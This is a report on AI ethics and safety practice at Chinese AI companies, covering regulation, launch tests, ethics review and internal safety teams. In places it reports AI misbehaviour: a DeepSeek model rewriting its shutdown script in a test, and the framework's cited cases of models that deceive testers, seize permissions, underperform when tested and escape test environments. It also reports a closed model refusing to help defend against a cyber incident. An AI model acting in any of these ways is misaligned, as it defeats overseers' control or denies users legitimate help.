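# AI ethics and safety practice in Chinese technology companies and labs, and how outsiders can influence it

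## Who builds advanced AI in China, and what does "safety" mean there?

Chinese technology companies and research labs build some of the world's most capable AI systems, including most of the strongest ones that anyone can download. Their ethics and safety practice is the work of keeping those systems from causing harm or breaking the law, which includes testing models before release, filtering their answers, reviewing research plans and deciding what to publish about the results. Chinese regulation requires some of this work, and the rest is voluntary. Governments, researchers and campaigners abroad have tried to change this practice by talking to Chinese colleagues, testing Chinese models, restricting trade and criticising in public.

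Statements about safety at "Chinese labs" need to name the company and the date, because practice changed quickly in 2026. In July, visitors to China's main AI conference reported that the labs paid very little attention to the risk of losing control of AI. On 3 December, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, published a risk policy that lists loss of control among its four main concerns.

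### The developers

Most advanced AI systems built in China are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Four large internet firms and five start-ups come up most often in discussions of safety.

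Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had big businesses before they had language models, so they can pay for AI out of other income. Alibaba makes its money mainly from online shopping and cloud computing, Tencent from games and social media, Baidu from search, and ByteDance from advertising in TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. Alibaba's cloud lets it maintain a family of models, Qwen, in many sizes. It has released most of them openly but has lately kept some closed, which the heads of Chinese labs describe as a business decision. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the most vocal Chinese advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released its Ernie 4.5 models for download. Meinhardt and colleagues also count Tencent and ByteDance among the large firms pursuing open models.

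The start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. They have less computing power than the internet firms, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have tended to focus on one flagship model each. Scientific American reported that Moonshot ran out of capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Moonshot still planned to give the model away within days so that others could run it. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, which matters because American export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy from Nvidia. MiniMax and StepFun are heavily funded start-ups of the same generation, and both release open models.

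DeepSeek's ownership is unusual. The Hangzhou company took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share himself. A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of that money, compared with 2% in the first round, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) relayed figures from The Information. These percentages are shares of the money raised, not of the company. The backers now include China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

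Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that text assistants earn little in China, with video generation the main exception. They also found that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad. They say DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its value rests on its status as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it. The labs therefore have reason to please both foreign customers and the Chinese state.

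### The institutions around them

Two government bodies do most of the regulating. The others write standards, run tests, or bring people together.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of AI services offered to the public. It is a state agency and a Communist Party office at the same time.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on AI industry policy and on the ethics review of AI research.
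- TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as the CAC's way of keeping influence over AI without rushing out new binding law.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT. It tests models and organises industry commitments, but regulating is the ministry's job.
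- The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is a state-backed association of companies and hosts their voluntary safety commitments.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, builds its own models and runs OpenCompass, a large system for testing other people's. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally demand a look at a company's model before release.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a coalition of existing institutions with a Tsinghua University address. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact tie is unclear, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* Institute. As of mid-2025 its work was mostly to represent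 China abroad, and it did not test models itself.
- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise with no regulatory power. It works with Chinese and foreign institutions, runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and publishes Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter in English.

China has no single AI safety institute that does what Britain's does. The technical expertise is mostly in Shanghai, while regulators in Beijing decide what to approve or forbid. Several of the bodies that test models also build them or answer to a ministry charged with promoting the industry.

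In this report's discussion of influence, "outsiders" are people and organisations based outside China: governments and their testing institutes, companies that buy or host Chinese models, universities, nonprofits, journalists, funders, and individuals acting on their own. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Concordia AI, for example, is a Chinese organisation, but foreigners get much of their knowledge of Chinese safety work through it.

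### Anquan, ethics and three kinds of work

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". Applied to AI, it can refer to protecting a server from hackers, keeping forbidden opinions out of a chatbot's answers, or making sure a model will not help someone build a weapon. Translators have to pick one English word, and the choice can mislead. When a Chinese company announces a new *anquan* team, readers cannot tell from the word alone which of these jobs the team will do.

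The most established sense of "safety" is content security, which means keeping a model's output within Chinese rules on politics, public order and other prohibited material. Testers typically ask a chatbot politically sensitive questions and check its answers for anything the authorities would object to. Singer and colleagues note that some institutions in CnAISDA run such tests, including tests for output that China considers harmful to its national image. The law requires content security work for services offered to the public.

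Ethics in the everyday sense covers privacy, discrimination, the protection of minors, and surveillance. At the Shanghai conference, for example, one company described free access to health data covering roughly 300 million patients a year, with complete records and more than 4,000 types of test. Someone has to decide whether a developer may train a model on those records, what to remove first, and whether the patients should have a say. Few Western discussions of "AI safety" would include these questions, though they affect far more people today than most of the topics usually discussed under that name.

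The third kind of work addresses frontier risk, which is large-scale harm from the most capable models: help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down a system. A tester might ask a model in many different wordings how to make a dangerous chemical, and record how often it gives usable advice. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have all carried out safety evaluations, and some of these resemble foreign evaluations for catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues add that their quality is sometimes hard to judge.

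Job titles do not follow these divisions. DeepSeek's new policy makes its AI science and technology ethics committee responsible for addressing cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. An "ethics" body in a Chinese company may therefore do work that a Californian lab would give to its safety team.

Observers disagree about how much weight each kind of work gets, even when they attended the same conference. In the reports by Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that the labs treat safety as compliance and give loss of control little priority, and that officials use the word mainly to mean information control. Paul Triolo, who also attended, saw a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025 and took President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety as a sign that China's safety researchers now deserve to be taken seriously. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since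 Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators and Triolo mostly research institutes. Events since July have supported Triolo's view. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks, and DeepSeek's policy followed in December. But having a policy does not make it routine practice, and content security is still the part of safety that a Chinese company cannot skip.

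### Open weights

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. If a developer keeps them private, people can use the model only through the developer's website, app or programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. DeepSeek publishes most of its models under the MIT License, which allows commercial use and redistribution with few conditions.

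The difference matters for safety because there are two kinds of safeguards. Developers can train some into the model itself, so that it declines certain requests. The provider runs others on its own servers, where it can filter questions and answers, monitor for suspicious accounts and cut users off. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without these server-side safeguards, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its policy, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) by the journalist Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁). A filter on DeepSeek's own app does not affect a copy running in a German data centre, whether the filter is meant to block weapons advice or to enforce Chinese political rules.

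Downloaded weights do include the model's built-in refusals, but anyone with modest means can remove these by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it a little further on examples of their choosing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for staged release, stresses that nobody can contain a model once it is out. A developer can fix a flaw overnight in a model it hosts, but the flaw stays in every downloaded copy that its owner does not replace.

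Concordia AI gave a DeepSeek model a task in which it could rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried to do so in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A single scenario is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it shows that a good result for the hosted service can't be assumed to hold for the downloaded model.

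Chinese developers have reasons to accept the trade-off. Open release wins them credibility among researchers and users abroad, and once a few firms had done it, the rest came under pressure to follow. It also suits the government because it puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world, as Tech Policy Press points out. But official support may have limits. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. By late October, China had new AI export controls, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

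### How far behind, and why it matters elsewhere

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months in general ability. Estimates differ mostly because people measure the gap differently. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, put the same DeepSeek model about eight months behind. CAISI used private tests, on which the model did worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Private tests are more trustworthy here because developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to public questions.

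The gap looks smaller in scores based on popularity. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that in March the top American model led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 2.7% on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. A lead of a few per cent on a leaderboard cannot be converted into months, and most people's everyday questions do not test the limits of a strong model.

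Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of one American closed model within 93 days but is still 11 to 12 points short of the top closed models on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that China's lag might grow to as much as nine months as export controls constrain its labs and American firms act against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

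For safety, the gap in specific dangerous skills matters more than the average gap, and in hacking it was much wider. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American governments ran in July. They included a benchmark that gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. These results gave little support, at least on hacking, to Chan's suggestion a week later in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) that a Chinese match for Anthropic's Mythos "might be around the corner". Mythos had set off an American debate about restricting the release of frontier models.

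Models that lag behind their rivals can still be widely used. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and 63% of the new modified models posted there that month were based on Chinese ones. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since nobody can see what happens to a model afterwards, but some of the uses are serious. Graylin and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face suffered a cyber incident in 2026, a closed American model refused requests for help with the defence, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did the work instead.

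That story is a fair argument for open weights, but attackers in any country can also get help from an open model without its maker's permission, once someone has trained the refusals out of it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that if Chinese regulators misjudge which models are safe to release openly, a dangerous one spreads worldwide and Beijing cannot recall it. Chinese models lag American ones by months rather than years, so a capability that American companies now restrict with filters and account checks could appear in a free download within a year. Whether it does will depend a good deal on tests and decisions at a handful of companies in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai.

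## What must companies do under Chinese rules?

China has no general AI law. The national legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft by mid-2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Three groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts. Two state media articles argued in April 2026 that such a law would be premature or too rigid, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

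Companies therefore work under narrower rules of different legal weight. Ministries issue binding "measures". TC260 writes technical standards, and the CAC uses one of them to judge whether a chatbot may launch. Regulators also publish guidance that is not strictly binding. Almost all the detailed rules on forbidden content are measures or launch standards, but loss of control is covered almost entirely by guidance.

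### From training data to launch

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to a start-up's chatbot once the public in mainland China can use it. They do not cover a model used only in the lab or by the company's own staff.

The practical detail is in TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI services, first issued as a technical document in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and Communist Party language, the 2025 standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and cover 31 listed risks. The 2024 document set the following samples and pass marks.

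| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or a classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to the question bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
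| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

Before training a model, a company must sample each source of text it plans to use and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Once it has assembled the data, its staff must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and software must screen a larger sample. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

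When the model is ready, testers draw questions from the bank and judge the answers. A model can give unacceptable answers to one question in ten and still pass this part. The refusal tests are stricter, and they check both that the model refuses some questions and that it answers others. It should answer some questions about China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, so a chatbot that declines everything political will fail. The developer has to teach the model which political questions to refuse and how to answer the others acceptably.

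The company then files the model with the CAC. The application, which includes the company's own safety assessment, goes first to the CAC's provincial office. The China Media Project stresses that a model must meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch, so the filing works more like a licence than the notification suggested by its Chinese name, *bei'an* (备案).

Further duties begin at launch. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that might mislead the public, and a hidden label identifying the content's source in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users if it is present. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers its chatbot has produced illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

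Since November 2025, cybersecurity rules have required ordinary network operators to report serious incidents to the provincial CAC office within four hours. This duty applies when an incident harms networks, data or services, so a lab that caught its own model deceiving testers, with no damage done, would not obviously have to tell anyone. TC260 has also published guidelines on classifying and responding to AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China.

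Some products carry extra obligations. If the start-up turns its chatbot into a companion that offers continuous emotional interaction, it falls under a regulation that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. The company may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and it needs a parent's consent for users under 14. When a user seems suicidal, the company must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over the conversation. AI Safety in China points out that this would have been difficult to carry out at scale, which is presumably why the agencies dropped it.

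### What the 31 risks are

An annex to the 2024 document sorts the 31 risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health | 50 |
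| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, misuse of a person's likeness, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medical or counselling services | 20 |

The first group, content security in the narrow sense, makes up about a quarter of the risks. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and companies choose how to distribute the other 870. Of the 1,130, 400 (about 35%) cover the first group. The minimums require slightly more questions about discrimination than about politics. The keyword list, however, must contain a minimum of 200 blocked terms for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

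Any European regulator would recognise much of what the standard covers, but all 31 risks concern what a chatbot's answers contain. None is specifically about help with designing a pathogen, though a tester could put such a question under terrorism or national security. Nor does the list include what a model might do when it can act on a computer, such as copying itself or disabling the software that monitors it.

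In the general part of its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to the long-term risks of frontier AI, to be cautious about systems that could deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves, and to watch for misuse in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It set no question bank, sample size or pass mark for any of these risks, so a company could pass every numbered test without having examined them.

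### The ethics review

The generative AI rules don't cover research that never reaches the public, but ethics review can still apply. On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued the AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures. These require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before the work goes ahead. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China notes that the final text drops this condition.

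An organisation can have an outside service centre do the review. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, which a service centre may also do if it did not do the first review of the same project.

What counts as high-risk matters a great deal here. China's general rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, name three kinds of AI work that need the second review, and MIIT carried them over into its 2025 draft:

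- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake.

A large public chatbot could fall under the second item, and an agent that runs hospital equipment under the third. A model that is unusually good at hacking or virology fits none of the items neatly. The list came out of concerns about persuasion and automated decisions, and a committee that follows it closely could approve a project that a frontier-risk team would want to stop.

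Enforcement is the other weak point. The 2023 rules don't set their own scale of fines. If an organisation skips a required review or fakes an approval, the authority with jurisdiction punishes it under existing laws, and it may also have to pay for damage. A large company can't easily predict what a missed review would cost.

Much will depend on standards that CAICT and another state institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, plan to write for risk assessment, the committees and the skills required of reviewers. CAICT has also signalled that it may explore setting up a review centre, so it could end up both writing the criteria and applying them.

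### Framework 3.0 on loss of control and biological misuse

TC260 has published a general framework on AI safety every September since 2024. In the first edition, the committee said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 it added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

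TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, treats part of the problem as having already happened. It lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the ordinary safety risks of models, next to hallucination. It warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. It also describes models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems.

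In the framework's preface, TC260 writes that AI is showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of that process. One of the framework's five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times, through law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

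Other passages show how broad *anquan* is. TC260 names promoting AI innovation as the first priority. It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also lists training data that leads a model to produce illegal information.

The 2025 edition was fairly specific about biological misuse. TC260 warned that training data contains basic theory on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists could use a model, especially one that can also search for documents, to learn how to make and use such weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpret this as new attention to weapons misuse in a document still focused on information content. On 15 September 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that AI could help make biological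 weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave no assessment but pointed to Framework 3.0, published the day before, according to the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体).

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can measure companies against it, so companies have reason to meet it first (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that following it may also win customers' trust.

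Chinese companies do face that kind of pressure, because they depend on the regulator's goodwill for their next filing. It works best when someone can measure compliance, which officials admit they often can't do yet. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, the website of China National Radio, 2026), a researcher at a state institute that helped write the framework described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

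This guidance is closest to firm rules where it covers agents. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocates. Chinese standards do let developers commission outside assessments.

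### Courts and penalties

Companies also face pressure from the courts. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published its first guidance to judges on AI disputes. The 24 articles cover cloned faces and voices, the digital "resurrection" of dead people, price discrimination by algorithm, copyright, and accidents with self-driving cars (*China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines*, 2026).

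For chatbots and other software, the court chose liability based on fault, so a provider is liable for harm caused by a chatbot's answer only if it was at fault. For example, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), a provider can be liable if someone notifies it that its system has produced infringing content and it fails to act in time. Users who deliberately get a model to produce such content can be liable too.

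Under the court's official commentary, the more independently a system acts, the greater the duty of care that developers and providers owe compared with users, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The court is stricter about AI in physical form, such as robots. A company that sells agents can expect a judge to ask what it did to prevent foreseeable accidents, and TC260's framework is an obvious reference for that judge. Voluntary guidance could acquire legal force this way, but the court's opinion is too recent for a body of cases to have settled whether it will.

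The notice rule suits a service that the developer hosts, but it is much less clear how the rule would apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Courts have decided AI cases under the older rules. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court held in a private lawsuit that using AI to recreate a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights. Xinhua calls it the country's first such case. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They had written instructions that got the underlying language model to produce sexual conversations. Both developers appealed.

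Regulators also run campaigns. In June 2025 the CAC announced that, in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and dealt with more than 3,700 accounts. Enforcement tightened again in 2026, mostly because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

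The authorities do enforce these rules, and a small developer can go to prison for breaking them. But these cases concern pornography, cloned voices, missing labels and forbidden content. None of them involved a penalty for releasing a model that could help with a cyberattack, or for failing to check whether it could.

### Are Chinese and Western ideas of safety converging?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says, more cautiously, that Chinese policy documents use "AI safety" ambiguously and that the term has begun to cover the risks that worry researchers abroad, including existential ones. If they are right, outsiders who want better frontier-risk work in China are encouraging work that has already begun.

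Alex Colville of the China Media Project disputed both claims in 2025. His main evidence was the TC260 launch standard, which puts violations of core socialist values at the top of its list of risks. Of the 17 companies that had signed a voluntary safety pledge in December 2024, 10 contributed to the standard. He concludes that when those companies promise "safety", they probably use the word in roughly the standard's sense. A body involved in drafting the standard also helped write sample questions, which vendors marketed as a supplement to it. Some of the questions present human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and others present academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism.

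Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named no programmes and praised the government's cultural work. Alibaba's Qwen suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives, and advised appreciating Uyghur culture within the limits of national unity. The test was small, with only three models and a handful of questions, but the results match what a developer would get by training a model to pass the refusal tests and give politically acceptable answers.

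The texts of the rules support Colville's account of what companies must do. A chatbot cannot launch until it passes a test with numerical thresholds for political content, and no comparable test exists for weapons or loss of control. But Colville plays down the other listed risks a little too much. Discrimination, privacy and harm to mental health together take up more of the prescribed questions than politics does.

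The later documents support Sheehan's view of where official concern is heading. Colville wrote before the second and third editions of the framework, and parts of the third read like a summary of Western research on models that deceive their testers. Chinese policy researchers follow that work closely. A 2025 report by CAICT and others, which Jeffrey Ding translated in his newsletter ChinAI, cites foreign studies of ways to get round models' safeguards and lists "value alignment lapses" among unknown risks. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, though its test plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In March TC260 set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries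 to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China.

Clark's "same" is harder to defend. Late in 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China observed that China's arms control white paper of the same period discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out biological, nuclear and cyber misuse. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi made his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. Even so, the commentators in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubted that China's leaders worry about alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) in the way that safety researchers abroad do.

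Chinese officials and experts now describe many of the same frontier risks as their Western counterparts, but officials have not required companies to test for them. The next TC260 standards could change that. The committee's priorities for 2026 include agents, safeguards and services that imitate human companions. If one of those standards sets a sample size and a pass mark for tests of whether a model resists shutdown or helps with a pathogen, and the CAC starts asking for the results at filing, Colville's objection will be much weaker. Until then, Chinese companies that test for frontier risks do so mainly by choice or because they expect someone to ask.

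## How is ethics and safety work organised inside the companies?

Chinese rules set out in detail how a company should check a chatbot's answers, but largely leave it to the company to look for frontier risks. Whether anyone looks for them depends on which staff have the job, whom they report to and what happens when they object.

### From principles to departments

Chinese firms started with lists of principles. In May 2018 Baidu's co-founder Robin Li set out four for AI, the first being that it should be safe and controllable. Later that year Tencent's Pony Ma said AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Megvii and SenseTime, both best known for face recognition, went a little further. Megvii published guidelines for the use of its technology in July 2019, and SenseTime set up an ethics council in January 2020. The concerns at the time were privacy, fairness and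 human control over automated decisions.

Ethics committees spread after March 2022, when the central government told organisations doing ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine and the life sciences to set them up. Alibaba announced one that September. Baidu and Ant Group, the payments company that grew out of Alibaba, followed in 2023. This timing suggests companies were mostly following the state. The ethics review measures of April 2026 have now made such committees compulsory.

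A review committee assesses projects that other people bring to it, so other staff have to train models to refuse some requests, run the tests and monitor the finished product. *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) relays a report by The Paper, a state-backed Shanghai newspaper, that most Chinese model teams had left safety and alignment to their company's general compliance system until October 2026. A compliance office has a strong reason to make sure a model's political answers are acceptable before a filing, but much less reason to test whether the model hides its capabilities.

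### ByteDance's two departments

ByteDance was the first large Chinese developer to break publicly with that arrangement. In October 2026 an internal email announced a new department inside Seed, its AI research unit, called Model-Alignment & Preparedness in English. Yan Lin leads it and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Members of the existing Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team are joining the department.

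The department's job is to write specifications of how models should behave, build safety evaluations, do alignment training, and set up protective systems and risk monitoring. It is supposed to keep agents within what their users intended and authorised. It also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, none of which has a numbered test in the launch standard. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* adds that the department should prepare for unforeseen threats.

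The day after the news came out, Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. It promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and said it would seek independent testing, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size, though it is in addition to the staff who transferred. The computing capacity would matter more than the extra people if ByteDance keeps its promise, since a safety team without chips can do little research of its own.

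Yan reports to Wu, who is also responsible for building ByteDance's models. One advantage is that a team inside the lab can change how a model is trained, whereas a compliance office at headquarters may first see the model when it is nearly finished. But Wu also has to release models, and the press accounts of the email do not mention any power for Yan to delay a release or appeal to someone above Wu.

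Two months earlier ByteDance had set up another department with *anquan* in its title, AI Data and Safety (AI数据与安全), and the two are easy to confuse. AI Data and Safety is a top-level department, equal in rank to Douyin and to the AI divisions Seed and Flow. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to run livestreaming and "platform responsibility" at TikTok.

Very little of the known work of ByteDance's AI data and safety department is safety work. 凤凰网's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026) describes the department as a merger of several data teams, including a global data team that dates from 2023 and the group's central data platform. Its listed tasks are all part of producing data for ByteDance's large models: setting standards, finding and buying data, synthesising and cleaning it, and evaluating its quality. TechNode noted in August that the same teams had previously served TikTok, Seed and Dola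 (the overseas version of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao).

The "cleaning" may include some safety work. A company has to remove illegal material from its data before it trains a model for the Chinese public, and a department that handles all the data is the natural place to do it. Wang's old job also suggests experience with content rules. But ByteDance had a more obvious reason than safety to promote its data teams that summer. In late July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed's staff that the company would "resolutely" not distil other firms' models, and a developer that gives up distillation needs a great deal of its own data. Early in the year, ByteDance had reportedly budgeted more than ten million dollars for data for just two kinds of model.

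### Z.ai, Alibaba and the rest

The Paper called Seed the first frontier lab in China with a separate safety and alignment department, but whether it was first depends on what counts as such a department. Z.ai had already described a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff in its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Center works on stopping jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), on classifiers that catch unsafe content, and on controls for the live service. Z.ai described all of this as immediate product safety, although the Institute had invited companies to list forward-looking research as well. The survey had no question about whom such teams report to.

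Z.ai was the only Chinese company to fill in the survey, so more is known about its emergency arrangements than about those of its Chinese rivals. It says it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this. It also reports that it held a live drill in the past year, has a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and has agreed 24-hour contacts with government agencies. These arrangements apply to the hosted service, not to downloaded copies of GLM.

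Alibaba divides ethics and safety work between a group in the Qwen team, which works on the model, and the company's security team, which forms a second layer. It also has an ethics committee, set up in 2022. The Future of Life Institute found no published governance structure that would show who decides when a product manager, a security engineer and a model researcher disagree about a launch.

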